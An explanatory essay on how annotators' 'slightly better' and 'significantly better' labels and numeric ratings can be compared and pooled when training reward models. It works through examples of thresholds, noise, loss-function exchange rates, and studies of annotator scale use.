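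So labels measure one person's utility differences against that person's own thresholds. Even this requires assuming that the noise is logistic and the same size on every pair. Surveys that ask people to report their happiness in a few categories rely on similar assumptions. The economists Bond and Lang re-examined that research and found that none of the results they checked held without an assumption about how happiness is distributed, partly because the top category has no upper limit. The label "significantly better" has no upper limit either. Plant (2024), in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*, replies that Bond and Lang show only what would follow if people reported their happiness very unevenly, and give no evidence that people do. That reply may justify assumptions about the shape of one person's scale, but it doesn't show how large that scale is relative to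 anyone else's.

### Equal noise or equal thresholds?

Suppose Ana and Ben also compare two drafts of a cover letter, and this time each picks draft A in 80% of comparisons, which corresponds to a preference of 1.39 noise units. But Ana uses the label "significantly better" only for preferences of at least 3 of her noise units, while Ben uses it for preferences of at least 1 of his.

| Judgement | Ana | Ben |
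|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 17% | 60% |
| A slightly better | 63% | 20% |
| B slightly better | 19% | 12% |
| B significantly better | 1% | 8% |

Ben uses the strong label for A more than three times as often as Ana does. He may prefer A more strongly, or he may choose "significantly better" more readily. The next table fixes Ana's noise at 1, her threshold at 3 and her preference at 1.39, and lists some of the values for Ben that fit his labels.

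| Assumption | Ben's noise | Ben's threshold | Ben's preference | Strength relative to Ana's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben is half as noisy as Ana | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | Half |
| Equal noise | 1 | 1 | 1.39 | Equal |
| Ben is twice as noisy as Ana | 2 | 2 | 2.77 | Double |
| Equal thresholds | 3 | 3 | 4.16 | Triple |

Every row predicts Ben's label percentages exactly. If the two annotators have equal noise, they care equally, and Ben has a lower threshold for the strong label. If they have equal thresholds, Ben cares three times as much as Ana, but his choices are also three times as noisy, so he picks A no more often than she does. Ben could even care half as much as Ana and still use the strong label far more often.

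Whether we assume equal noise or equal thresholds doesn't matter for the cover letter, because Ana and Ben both want draft A. But the multiplier applies to all of Ben's utilities, so the choice changes the result for the loan question. With noise of 1 each, Ana preferred the blunt answer by 2 and Ben preferred the careful one by 1, so the blunt answer wins. If we assume equal thresholds instead, Ben's 1 becomes a 3, and the same labels support the careful answer.

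Ana and Ben can't have both the same noise and the same threshold, because their thresholds in noise units are 3 and 1. An analyst therefore can't treat them as alike in both respects just because there is no other evidence of a difference. An analyst who was equally unsure about noise and thresholds, and had no view on who cares more, might compromise by multiplying Ben's utilities by √3, or about 1.7. The blunt answer would then win by 0.27. The multiplier comes from the analyst's prior beliefs about how much people vary, and someone who expected noise to vary more than thresholds would choose a larger one.

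The standard ordinal model assumes that annotators have equal noise and equal thresholds, and labels can refute the two assumptions together. Bond and Lang ran a test of this kind on happiness surveys. Assuming that happiness is normally distributed on some common scale, they tested whether people report it in the same way, and rejected this in every case they could test. A rejection shows that at least one assumption is false but not which one, so an analyst still wouldn't know whether to adjust Ben's thresholds or his noise.

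Another way to get a common unit is to assume that all annotators share the same utilities. A difference in consistency must then be a difference in noise. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, take this approach with binary choices. Their model has one reward function for everyone and multiplies the reward gap by a personal factor k, which depends on information about the annotator such as age or gender:

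P(annotator picks A) = σ(k × (r_A − r_B))

If k is 1 for everyone, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. If k can vary, doubling it and halving every reward gap leaves the probability unchanged. Liu and colleagues fix the overall unit by assuming that part of the formula for k is already known. They read k as a person's rationality or expertise, and a negative k means that the person tends to pick the worse response. But a large k could equally mean that an annotator is careful or that they feel strongly. Reading k as rationality relies on the assumption that everyone has the same utilities, which fails on questions like the loan. If most annotators wanted blunt answers, Ben's steady preference for careful ones would lower his k, and he would be treated as a poor judge.

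Liu and colleagues' survey on the statistics of human feedback lists several quantities a developer might want to estimate from people who disagree, including an average utility, a utility for each subgroup and a utility for each user. It leaves open when sparse and conflicting comparisons can identify them. Under the threshold model, labels can identify the average utility only with an added assumption about noise, thresholds or the utilities themselves, because averaging requires a common unit across people and the labels alone don't supply one.

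### What subtracting two ratings removes

Ratings look more promising, because a number out of 100 seems to come with its unit attached. In the simplest model of scale use, a person's rating is

rating = a + b × utility

where a is the offset and b is the stretch. Subtracting the ratings of two responses gives

rating of A − rating of B = b × (utility of A − utility of B)

The offset in each annotator's scale is gone, but the stretch remains. For example, three annotators could feel exactly the same about two responses, with utilities of 4 for A and 2 for B on a common scale.

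| Annotator | Offset | Stretch | Rating of A | Rating of B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 20 | 5 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Dev | 60 | 5 | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Esme | 10 | 20 | 90 | 50 | 40 |

Dev gives much higher ratings than Cara, but their rating differences are the same. Esme's difference is four times as large, so a developer who used rating differences as margins would give her a margin four times as large, even though her preference is no stronger. Her ratings would be the same if she had a stretch of 5 and cared four times as much, so ratings leave the multiplier free too.

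Even the offset cancels only if it is the same for both ratings. If Cara scores A, becomes five points stricter and then scores B, the difference between her scores is 15 instead of 10. If Dev rates only A and Cara rates only B, subtracting Cara's score from Dev's gives 50, most of which comes from Dev's generosity.

The formula also assumes that each step on the scale is worth the same amount to the person using it. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) begin by questioning this assumption in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*. They examine the usual way of comparing text-generating systems, in which annotators rate samples of each system's output and the system with the higher average wins. On a scale from 1 to 5, an annotator might use 1 for unusable text and 2 for poor but readable text, but see little difference between a 4 and a 5. Both steps still count as one point. Ethayarajh and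 Jurafsky cite a survey of the field in which 31 of 38 papers with such scales treated the steps as equal, and only one of them justified doing so. If the steps are unequal, a margin of one point can represent very different strengths of preference, even within one person's ratings.

Equal steps don't fully solve the problem, because rounding to whole numbers still loses part of the utility. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky imagine an annotator with utilities between 0 and 5 who rounds each one up. Suppose system X always produces text worth 2.9 to this person, while system Y alternates between 2.1 and 3.1. Y's true average is 2.6, so the annotator prefers X. But X is always rated 3, while Y is rated 3 and 4 alternately, which gives Y the higher average rating, 3.5. Rounding has added 0.1 to X's average and 0.9 to Y's, and the difference of 0.8 is more than X's true lead of 0.3. The ratings reverse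 the preference whenever rounding adds more to the worse system's average than to the better system's, and the difference is larger than the better system's true lead.

This kind of reversal can happen only when the true averages are less than one point apart, because rounding up adds less than a point. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that new systems often improve only slightly on old ones, so such small gaps are common. Rounding also obscures the strength of a single preference, because a one-point difference in ratings can reflect a utility difference of almost zero or almost two points. For example, utilities of 2.99 and 3.01 get ratings of 3 and 4, and so do utilities of 2.01 and 4.

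### Why a shared 0-to-100 scale is not enough

A longer scale reduces rounding error, which is why Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend one. They also explain that it doesn't make annotators' scores comparable, because one person may give scores between 0 and 10 and another between 90 and 100 on the same 0-to-100 scale.

Their example is less damaging than it looks, because both people use a range of ten points and so may differ only by an offset. An offset cancels out of the comparison if both people rate both systems, but distorts it if they rate different ones. A difference in how widely annotators spread their scores is more serious. If one annotator keeps to scores between 45 and 55 and another uses the whole line, the second person's largest possible difference is ten times the first's, and averaging their ratings gives the second person far more weight even when both rate everything.

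Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested a replacement for ratings with 90 crowdworkers, using stories by human writers and by four sizes of GPT-3, an early large language model. Each worker read stories for five prompts, rated every story from 1 to 5, and estimated the percentage chance that one system was a better writer than another. Earlier research suggested five results to expect, such as each larger model beating the next smaller one. The percentage estimates confirmed all five, but the average ratings confirmed only two and put the human writers 0.39 points below the largest model.

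If the five expected results are right, the experiment is good evidence that averaged ratings can lose real preferences. It is weaker evidence about differences between annotators, because the same people rated every system, so their offsets cancelled, and because the new method also changed the question from single stories to whole systems. The new method also doesn't measure how strong a preference is. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky regard percentages as comparable between people because they all lie between 0 and 100% and have a fixed meaning, but they acknowledge that a percentage gives the probability of a preference and not its size. For example, someone who is 90% sure that X is better may hardly care which system writes the story.

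### Agreement on the best and worst outcomes

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky take their condition for comparable ratings from decision theory. Boutilier (2003), in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, considers a program that has to make decisions for a user without knowing exactly what the user wants. The program can list the utility functions the user might have, give each a probability, and choose the option with the highest average expected utility. This average is the "expected expected utility" of the title. But, as Boutilier explains, the program's choice is sensitive to how one writes each utility function down.

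In the standard theory of choice under risk, adding a constant to all of someone's utilities, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the choices they describe. The constant and the multiplier correspond to the offset and stretch of a rating scale. But when several people's utilities are averaged, multiplying one person's by ten gives them ten times the weight.

Fixing two points on a utility scale removes both of its free numbers. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) describes the common convention of giving a person's best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. Gambles then determine the utilities in between. If Ana finds a response exactly as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the response has a utility of 0.7.

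According to Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, Boutilier proved that an average is meaningful if everyone agrees on which outcomes are best and worst, and everyone gives the best outcome one shared utility and the worst outcome another. The proof also uses a standard assumption that such gambles exist. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky apply this result to annotators, each with a personal utility function.

Asking annotators which outcomes they think are best and worst would test the first condition, but asking them can't test the second. Suppose that on a true common scale the distance from worst to best is 10 for Ana and 30 for Ben. Setting both people's endpoints to 0 and 1 removes this threefold difference. Ben's choices between gambles would not reveal the mistake, because they depend only on where each response lies between his own worst and best outcomes. If people have equal amounts at stake between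 the two endpoints, the method recovers the common scale. Otherwise, it still gives each annotator the same total range, which might be a fair way to share influence but doesn't measure how much they care.

Boutilier's original problem has a single user, and the competing utility functions are guesses about that user. With many annotators, the functions belong to different people, so giving them equal endpoints is a claim about how one person's stakes compare with another's.

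Translation is the task where Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think the conditions might hold. A correct translation and an incorrect one give all annotators the same top and bottom of the scale, and WMT, an annual competition for translation systems, has supplied annotators with high-quality references since 2017. One reference item would not be enough, because it fixes only one of the two free numbers in an annotator's scale.

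Open-ended requests don't meet the first condition. Many different stories can be excellent, for example, and people disagree about which is best. On the loan question, Ana's ideal answer is blunt and could be close to the worst Ben can imagine. The condition is therefore least likely to hold on the prompts where a common scale matters most.

### The case for shared thresholds

People can tell each other how strongly they feel. If one friend says film A is "slightly better" than film B and a second friend says it is "much better", most listeners would guess that the second friend has the stronger preference, and they would usually be right.

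Plant builds an argument on this for questions such as "How happy are you, on a scale of 0 to 10?" People who answer a survey generally want researchers to understand them, which fits the philosopher Paul Grice's view of conversation as cooperative. They can't agree on a scale in advance, so each has to choose the interpretation that others are most likely to choose, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. When asked where and when to meet a stranger in New York, Schelling's students most often picked the information booth at Grand Central Station at noon. Plant thinks the focal point for a rating scale is equal steps from the least to the most happiness that people realistically experience. Researchers would misunderstand someone who used a private scale, just as listeners would misunderstand someone who called a dog a cat. People don't have to work this out step by step,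 because they learn the convention along with the language.

Annotators have more help than survey respondents in using labels the same way. Their labels are ordinary words, their employers can train them with examples, and written guidelines can define each word, as NVIDIA's do. If this works, annotators' thresholds should be close together, and Ben's frequent use of "significantly better" would suggest that he cares more.

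Thresholds don't have to match exactly either. Plant distinguishes noise, meaning random differences between people that cancel in a large sample, from bias, which persists however many people answer. With ratings, the distinction can be made exact. If b is a person's stretch and d is the person's utility difference, then across annotators

average of (b × d) = average b × average d + covariance of b and d

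If people with a large stretch want the same things, on average, as everyone else, the covariance is zero and the average rating difference has the right sign. Suppose half the annotators prefer the blunt answer by 2 and half prefer the careful one by 1, so the true average preference is for the blunt answer, by 0.5. If stretches of 1 and 3 are equally common in both camps, the blunt answer's average rating is higher by 1. If instead everyone in the blunt camp has a stretch of 1 and everyone in the careful camp has 3, the careful answer's average rating is higher by 0.5.

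Defenders of the labels need to show only that differences in how annotators use the scale are unrelated to what they want. But many datasets have only one to four judgements per item, so chance differences won't cancel out on any single prompt. Scale use and tastes may also be correlated, because people who share a language, a culture or an employer may share both.

Plant's focal point is also less obvious for AI responses than for happiness. Plant accepts that people judge against a reference class. "Very tall" probably means a greater height to a Dutchman than to an Albanian, because Dutch men are on average more than three inches taller. For happiness, Plant expects the endpoints to be similar everywhere, since people in every society know love and bereavement. Annotators have no comparable shared experience to set the endpoints for a cover letter. An annotator who has spent a month on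 a weak model's output has seen much larger differences between responses than one who has compared only two strong models, and may save "significantly better" for larger gaps.

Plant's evidence is about whether people use scales consistently. In a study by van Praag, subjects placed phrases from "very bad" to "very good" on a line from 1 to 1000, and spaced them roughly equally. In a YouGov survey, people gave broadly overlapping scores between 0 and 10 to words such as "average" and "fantastic". Plant concedes that the published YouGov figures are aggregates, which could hide individuals who put every word near the middle.

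Figures for each annotator would still not fix one annotator's scale relative to another's. Plant's proposed test assumes that people mean the same thing by the same words, and checks whether they attach the same numbers to those words. For graded comparisons, that assumption is in doubt. If Ben feels everything three times as strongly as Ana, but needs differences three times as large before he changes his word or his number, he will match words to numbers just as she does. The test can show that the word and number scales agree, but both could be off by the same factor.

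A study by Oswald comes closer to supporting the argument because it includes a measure from outside the scale. Participants marked their own height on a line from "very short" to "very tall", and the researchers measured them. The marks rose almost linearly with actual height, and the correlation was 0.8. This is some evidence that equal distances on the line represent equal differences in height, at least for a visible quantity with familiar limits. The study provides little evidence about how much each person stretches the scale, because each participant rated only one height and a correlation of 0.8 leaves about a third of the variation in the marks unexplained.

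The equivalent for preferences would be a measure of strength that doesn't depend on the labels. With one, a researcher could have many annotators judge the same pairs and check whether those who care equally choose the same label. The researcher would have to repeat the check after training and with the written guidelines in use, to see whether either brings the annotators' thresholds closer together. The test needs pairs like the loan example, where both answers are sound and the annotators want different things. Agreement on how much worse a wrong answer is than a right one would be little evidence of a shared scale, since annotators can reach it by following the rubric.

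## Whose preferences gain weight when the labels are pooled?

Developers train reward models without knowing whether their annotators' thresholds match, so in practice they treat a given label as meaning the same strength of preference from every annotator. When annotators disagree, whose preferences prevail in the reward model depends on the choice of loss function.

### One annotator on each side

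Suppose Ana marks the blunt answer, A, "significantly better", and Ben marks the careful answer, B, "slightly better". The reward gap d is A's reward minus B's. If the developer discards the strength labels, the loss is −log σ(d) − log σ(−d), which is lowest at d = 0 because the two preferences count equally.

With margins of 3 and 1, the loss becomes

L(d) = −log σ(d − 3) − log σ(−d − 1)

Ana's label pushes the gap d up with a force of σ(3 − d), and Ben's pushes it down with a force of σ(1 + d). The forces balance when 3 − d = 1 + d, so d = 1, which is half the difference between the two margins.

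With weights of 3 and 1, the balance is 3σ(−d) = σ(d). Since σ(d)/σ(−d) = e^d, the gap is log 3, or 1.10.

Afsharrad and colleagues list example soft targets of 0.95 for "significantly better" and 0.75 for "slightly better". With these targets, Ana's label gives A a 95% chance of being the better response. Ben's gives B a 75% chance, which leaves 25% for A. The loss depends only on the average of A's two chances, 95% and 25%, which is 60%, so the best gap is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41.

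All three methods favour Ana, and margins and weights give her nearly the same lead. Their results diverge once the two sides differ in number.

### Six against four

Now suppose six people mark A "slightly better" and four mark B "significantly better". If the strengths are ignored, the gap is log(6/4), or +0.41, and A wins because more people preferred it.

With weights, the six contribute 6 × 1 = 6 and the four contribute 4 × 3 = 12, so the gap is log(6/12), or −0.69, and B wins. With soft targets, A's average probability is (6 × 0.75 + 4 × 0.05)/10 = 0.47, so the gap is log(0.47/0.53), or −0.12, and B wins narrowly.

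With margins, the forces balance when

6σ(1 − d) = 4σ(3 + d)

Substituting x for e^d gives 2e²x² − e³x − 3 = 0. The positive solution is x = 1.495, so the gap is +0.40. A wins by almost exactly as much as it would have if nobody had recorded strengths.

The side with the greater force at a gap of zero wins, because the gap then moves towards that side. For each loss, the table shows the exchange rate between strong and weak labels, meaning how many "slightly better" votes balance one "significantly better" vote. It also shows how large a minority must be to win if all its members use the strong label and all its opponents use the weak one.

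| Method | Gap, Ana against Ben | Gap, six against four | Votes per strong label | Minority needed to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No strengths | 0 | +0.41 | 1 | None can |
| Margins 3 and 1 | +1.00 | +0.40 | 1.3 | 43% |
| Soft targets 0.95 and 0.75 | +0.41 | −0.12 | 1.8 | 36% |
| Ordinal regression | +1.45 | −0.51 | 2.2 | 32% |
| Weights 3 and 1 | +1.10 | −0.69 | 3 | 25% |
| Weights 10 and 1 | +2.30 | −1.90 | 10 | 9% |

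Margins come so close to vote counting because the force of a label can't exceed 1. At a gap of zero, a label with margin m pushes with a force of σ(m), which is 0.73 for a margin of 1 and 0.95 for a margin of 3. The six therefore push with a total force of 4.4 and the four with 3.8. Larger margins wouldn't help the four much, and even infinite ones would leave A ahead by 0.31. A margin of zero already gives a force of 0.5, so no label can count more than twice as much as another, and a side with over two-thirds of the annotators always wins.

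The match between +0.40 and +0.41 is partly luck. If all ten people had ticked "slightly better", the margins would have widened A's lead to 0.73, and the four strong labels bring it back down to 0.40. The winner doesn't depend on luck, though. Meta's smaller margins, 1 and 1/3 for the same two labels, give an exchange rate of 1.25, so tripling them hardly changes who wins a dispute. Ana gained a full point from her margin only because she and Ben had one vote each. A small advantage in force was then enough to move the gap, and it had to move a long way before the forces were equal.

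The ordinal regression row uses the thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 from the earlier example. Ordinal regression treats the strongest label the same way the margin loss does, but the four win because the upper threshold on "slightly better" limits the gap, so each of the six weak labels pushes with a force of 0.44 instead of 0.73.

None of these methods can record that a question is divisive. If five people mark A "significantly better" and five mark B "significantly better", every loss in the table gives a gap of zero, as it would if all ten barely cared. Halpern and colleagues describe this problem for binary choices, where one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split between strong opposing views. They report that two comparisons per person would be enough to recover the mix of preferences under mild conditions. Strength labels do distinguish the two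 populations in the data, but a single reward gap can't represent the difference.

### Disputes spread over many prompts

Most datasets contain few direct clashes like these. Meta had one annotator label each comparison, and NVIDIA's filtering removes pairs on which the kept annotators preferred different responses. The exchange rates still matter because a reward model uses the same parameters to score every response. If Ana rewards bluntness on one prompt and Ben penalises it on another, their labels push whichever parameters detect bluntness in opposite directions, much as if Ana and Ben had judged the same pair.

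Halpern and colleagues prove that a reward model that adds up fixed features of a response can rank A below B even though every annotator prefers A to B. This can happen because widening the reward gap on other, more influential comparisons can reduce the total loss by more than the error on that pair adds. The theorem covers ordinary losses that ignore preference strength. Weighting by strength gives developers, and indirectly annotators, another way to make some comparisons more influential than others.

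### When strong words are only a habit

If the aim is to satisfy the larger total of preference, B should win the six-against-four dispute when the preference of the four is more than 1.5 times as strong as that of the six, and A should win when it is less. The weighted loss uses a ratio of 3, so B wins. Ignoring the labels is equivalent to using a ratio of 1, so A wins.

If the four use strong words freely but feel no more strongly than the other six, the weighted loss wrongly overrules the six. If the four do feel three times as strongly, the margin loss gives the wrong result. The labels are the same in both cases, so a developer has to assume one or the other, even when choosing a loss that looks cautious.

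For the weighted loss, the effect of habit separates neatly from the effect of numbers. If n_A and n_B are the numbers of annotators on each side, and w_A and w_B are the average weights of their labels, then

gap = log(n_A / n_B) + log(w_A / w_B)

The first term is the vote. The second is zero whenever both sides use strong labels equally often, no matter how often that is. Suppose all ten people feel equally strongly, but each has a 50% chance of being someone who always ticks "significantly better", whichever response they prefer. The average weight is then about 2 on both sides, and A usually wins. With only ten people, chance can still put most of the strong labels on one side, so B wins 5% of the time and ties 12%. With a thousand people split in the same proportions, B would almost never win or tie.

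Annotators' habits of choosing strong or weak labels average out only across people, because each annotator's habit is the same on the first label and the ten-thousandth. A dataset of a million labels from thirty annotators therefore offers only thirty chances for the habits to cancel. A single prolific annotator who favors strong labels could shift the reward model on every question where that person's views are unusual.

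Adding annotators doesn't help if the habit is common in a group that also tends to share a preference, such as speakers of one language who tend to want careful answers. The second term of the formula then settles at a fixed value, and the gap stays at −0.69 however many people give labels in those proportions.

On HelpSteer3's scale from −3 to 3, the labels have a standard deviation of 2.04 in the general part but 1.70 in the multilingual part, which a different contractor's annotators judged. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on this data with the weighted loss, which gives the multilingual comparisons less weight on average, whatever the reason for the narrower spread. The lower weights were appropriate if the multilingual responses really were closer in quality, but if the contractors' habits explain the difference, those comparisons had less influence on average than they should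 have had.

### From 3, 2, 1 to 10, 3, 1

In 2024 the AI company INF released a reward model trained on about 80,000 existing preference pairs. INF had GPT-4o grade how much better each chosen response was. It began with the weights of 3, 2 and 1 that Wang and colleagues had used for HelpSteer2-Preference, then changed them to 10, 3 and 1 because the model performed better.

In the six-against-four dispute, the new weights change the totals from 6 against 12 to 6 against 40, and the gap from −0.69 to −1.90. One "significantly better" now balances ten "slightly better" labels, so a tenth of the annotators can outweigh the rest if the rest all choose "slightly better". The middle label gains much less, rising from two votes to three. Moving from "better" to "significantly better" used to increase an annotator's influence by 50% and now more than triples it, so where each annotator draws the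 line between those two labels matters far more.

INF's experience is weak evidence for using these weights on human labels. Its model card doesn't compare scores under the old and new weights. The finished model topped RewardBench in December 2024 with 95.1, but INF had also changed the layer that produces the score and averaged two trained models. More importantly, GPT-4o graded every pair, and the original dataset already labelled which response was better. A weight of 10 could therefore make one pair count more than another, but it could not favour one person's view of what people want over another's.

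*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses the same weights of 10, 3 and 1 in a baseline. It calls them a margin, although its formula multiplies the loss by them. The two responses are labelled separately, and the pair gets a weight of 10 if one is "good" and the other "bad", 3 if they are one level apart and 1 if they are on the same level. On role-play dialogues labelled for quality by six human experts, the weights raised the average over four measures from 63.5 to 64.2. The gain was larger when general data was added to the training set, with the average rising from 66.3 to 67.9.

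These gains come from labels on which people had already agreed. The paper accepted a quality label only if at least two experts agreed on it, and it discarded as errors any pairs in which the chosen response had the lower quality level. It counts as real disagreement a case where one annotator labels a pair "good" and "normal" and another labels it "good" and "bad". Both annotators prefer the same response, so a weight of 3 or 10 changes how much the pair matters but not which response it favors. A developer who applied the same weights to people with opposite preferences would be relying on a result from labels without that conflict.

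### What pooled choices can recover without strength labels

Leaving out the strengths doesn't treat everyone's preferences equally either. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias show in *The Sign Estimator* (2025) that ordinary reward training discounts strong preferences. In their model, each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with that user's own utilities in place of rewards, and the developer wants to learn the average utility across users.

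In their simplest example, 70% of users prefer A by 1 and 30% prefer B by some larger amount M. If M is 4, the average preference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so B is better on average. But users still choose A 0.7σ(1) + 0.3σ(−4) = 51.7% of the time, and A gets the higher reward. Raising M to 100 lowers the average preference to −29.3, but A's share falls only to 51.2%, because the 30% already choose B 98% of the time when M is 4 and can't go above 100%.

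Aouad and colleagues also derive how this affects a model that scores responses by their features. If the differences in features between responses follow a normal distribution, the learned reward points in the direction of a weighted average of users' utilities. A user's weight is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the user picks a given response. Choices that split 50/50 contribute 0.25 to this average, and choices that split 90/10 contribute 0.09, so decided users get less weight. Even the most decided users still influence the learned reward, because their weight shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the strength of their preferences, and the product of weight and strength levels off instead of falling to zero. Aouad and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they conclude that these users are ignored in the limit. In the 70/30 example, the 30% still have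 their full share of the votes.

The discount can still produce a learned reward that favours something the population as a whole doesn't. One of the paper's examples can be put in terms of a response's accuracy and length. Half the users value accuracy at 2 and length at −1, while the other half value accuracy at 0 and length at 1. The average is 1 for accuracy and 0 for length. But the first half have stronger preferences and so get less weight, about 0.14 against 0.21. The learned reward therefore favours longer responses, with a coefficient on length nearly a quarter of that on accuracy.

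Aouad and colleagues propose replacing the usual loss with one that counts only whether the model ranks each pair as the annotator did. This "sign estimator" follows the majority on each pair as far as the model allows and ignores the size of the majority. It works if users' utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, so that for every user who likes a response more than average, another likes it less by the same amount. If two responses have equal average utility, these deviations cancel and the choices split evenly. Raising one response's average utility makes everyone more likely to pick it, so the response with the higher average utility gets the majority.

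Under that assumption, the method recovers the ranking of responses by average utility without any strength labels, but not the size of the gaps between them. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the method finds their relative weights but not the overall scale. A developer can compensate for the unknown scale by adjusting how hard to push the language model towards high scores.

The test used 200 simulated people, each based on a real American's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each person was to prefer one response over another on 43,834 pairs. Ordinary training ranked 12% of the pairs differently from the true average utility, and the sign estimator reduced this to 8%. It also did better than a method that used each user's identity to sort people into groups. The simulated population didn't have to meet the symmetry assumption, so the method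 tolerates some departure from it. But the "true" utilities came from the choice probabilities, so the test, like the theory, assumes equal noise for everyone.

The symmetry assumption also does not hold in the 70/30 dispute that began this analysis. With M at 4, most users are 1.5 above the average preference and the rest are 3.5 below it. The sign estimator would follow the 51.7% majority and choose A, as ordinary training does. To choose B, a developer would need evidence that the 30% care more. If the 30% all ticked "significantly better" and the others ticked "slightly better", weights of 3 and 1 would reverse the result. But the weights would also reverse it if the 30% ticked the stronger label only because they use it more freely.

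## How differently do annotators use the same response scale?

How often strong labels mislead a reward model depends on how much annotators differ in their use of the scale. In one dataset, 35 people scored the harmfulness of an AI-generated picture from 0 to 4. The prompt for the picture was "stubbed toe nothing gory". One person scored it 0, four scored it 1, fourteen scored it 2, ten scored it 3 and six scored it 4. The picture may have upset some people more than others, or some may have been readier to give high scores. Most of the evidence from AI annotation can't separate these two explanations.

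### Safety ratings from 30 groups

In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) used this dataset to study "responsiveness to severity", meaning how reliably people's scores rise as an image becomes more harmful. The raters belonged to 30 groups, one for each combination of five ethnicities, three age bands and two genders. If a group had several scores for an image, the researchers used the most common one. Nobody can observe harmfulness directly, so they compared the scores with safe-or-unsafe labels from experts who followed written guidelines.

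Their first measure, called monotonic precision area, tests whether each step up the scale indicates more danger. It uses the share of expert verdicts that were "unsafe" among the images given each score from 0 to 4. For every pair of scores, the lower score's share is subtracted from the higher score's share. The differences are then added up and divided by the largest possible total, 6. If the five shares were 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, the differences would add up to 3.6 and the measure would be 0.60. Any pair in which the higher score has the lower share reduces the total.

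The second measure, weighted recall area, is the chance that an image marked unsafe gets a higher score than an image marked safe. A tie counts as a failure.

Judged against the experts, the Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest values on the first measure but did about as well as the others on the second. They could tell unsafe images from safe ones, but the steps of their scale were less informative. For example, among East Asian raters as a whole, the share of "unsafe" verdicts didn't rise consistently between scores of 1 and 3. The next table shows the first measure for each ethnic group and type of harm.

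| Group | Sexual content | Violence | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Black | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| South Asian | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| East Asian | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Latinx | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Latinx raters rank last on sexual content, second on violence and tied for first on bias. A general habit, such as avoiding high numbers, would probably lower their figures for all three, so the result for sexual content looks more like disagreement with the experts than a difference in scale use.

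The ranking also depends on whom the groups are compared with. When Mishra and colleagues used the scores of all the other raters instead of the experts' verdicts, the Black groups had the lowest figures on both measures. A group's habits don't change with the comparison, so habits alone can't explain the new ranking either.

Scale use can still affect both measures. Someone who gives a 4 to every image the experts call unsafe and a 0 to every other image gets a perfect 1.00 on the second measure but only 0.17 on the first, because the first also depends on how many of the five scores a person uses. When Mishra and colleagues simulated raters lowering some of their scores without changing their view of the images, the second measure fell sharply while the first hardly changed. They therefore list response habits, as well as real disagreement, as possible causes of a low figure.

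They also applied the measures to a dataset of 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity from 0 to 4, this time using other raters' scores as the standard. Groups to whom religion was important had lower values on the first measure, and people aged 18 to 24 did best on the two measures combined. The dataset's creators had suggested that young people might know the slang better. If so, some differences in ratings come from how well raters understand the text, rather than from how they use the scale or how strongly they feel.

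Group membership also explains little of the variation between people. In the image dataset, agreement within ethnic groups ranged from 0.23 to 0.27 and agreement with people outside the group ranged from 0.23 to 0.25, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing each group to its most common score hides most of the differences between individuals, which are the ones that matter when a developer combines Ana's labels with Ben's.

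### When people choose their own scale

In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) asked eight people to rate short clips of simulated robots and let them decide how many rating classes to use. The robots were Reacher, an arm that should move to a target and stay there, and Hopper, which has one leg and should hop forward without falling. All eight people received the same guidance on what counted as good and bad behaviour, and seven worked in computing or AI.

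Individual raters used from 4 to 12 classes. The average was 6.22 for Reacher (standard deviation 2.30) and 6.57 for Hopper (standard deviation 2.26). These averages are only a rough guide, because Kharyal and colleagues report seven raters for Reacher and six for Hopper, and whole numbers of classes from that many people can't produce them.

The range matters more than the averages because a developer who used raw rating differences as margins could give one person a margin almost four times as large as another's for the same two clips. With classes numbered from zero, the largest possible difference is 3 for someone using four classes and 11 for someone using twelve.

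This is unusually direct evidence that people prefer different scales even when they have similar material and the same instructions. It doesn't show that they felt differently about the clips, because someone with twelve classes may notice more differences between two clumsy hops without caring more about them. A fixed scale from 1 to 5 would stop people from choosing different numbers of classes, but each person would still have to decide how to fit their own distinctions into five steps.

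Kharyal and colleagues avoided combining scales by training separate reward models for each participant. Their method uses only the order of that person's rating classes. On Hopper, robots trained this way reached an average final score of 1,410, compared with 724 for an earlier method that needs fixed boundaries between classes. So one person's ratings can be useful even when we don't know how they compare with other people's.

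### Two raters with the same rubric

Developers usually give annotators more help than this. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) had 15 native Korean speakers rate chatbot responses from 1 to 5. Each annotator received a scoring rubric, a reference answer that deserved a 5, and a 30-minute training session with examples. Two annotators rated each response independently and had to justify their scores.

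| Difference between the two ratings | Korean annotators | Two people choosing at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2% | 20% |
| One point | 30.7% | 32% |
| Two points or more | 17.1% | 48% |

The annotators agreed far more often than they would by chance, but about one pair of ratings in six still differed by at least two points, half the length of the scale. According to Son and colleagues, about 8% differed by more than two points.

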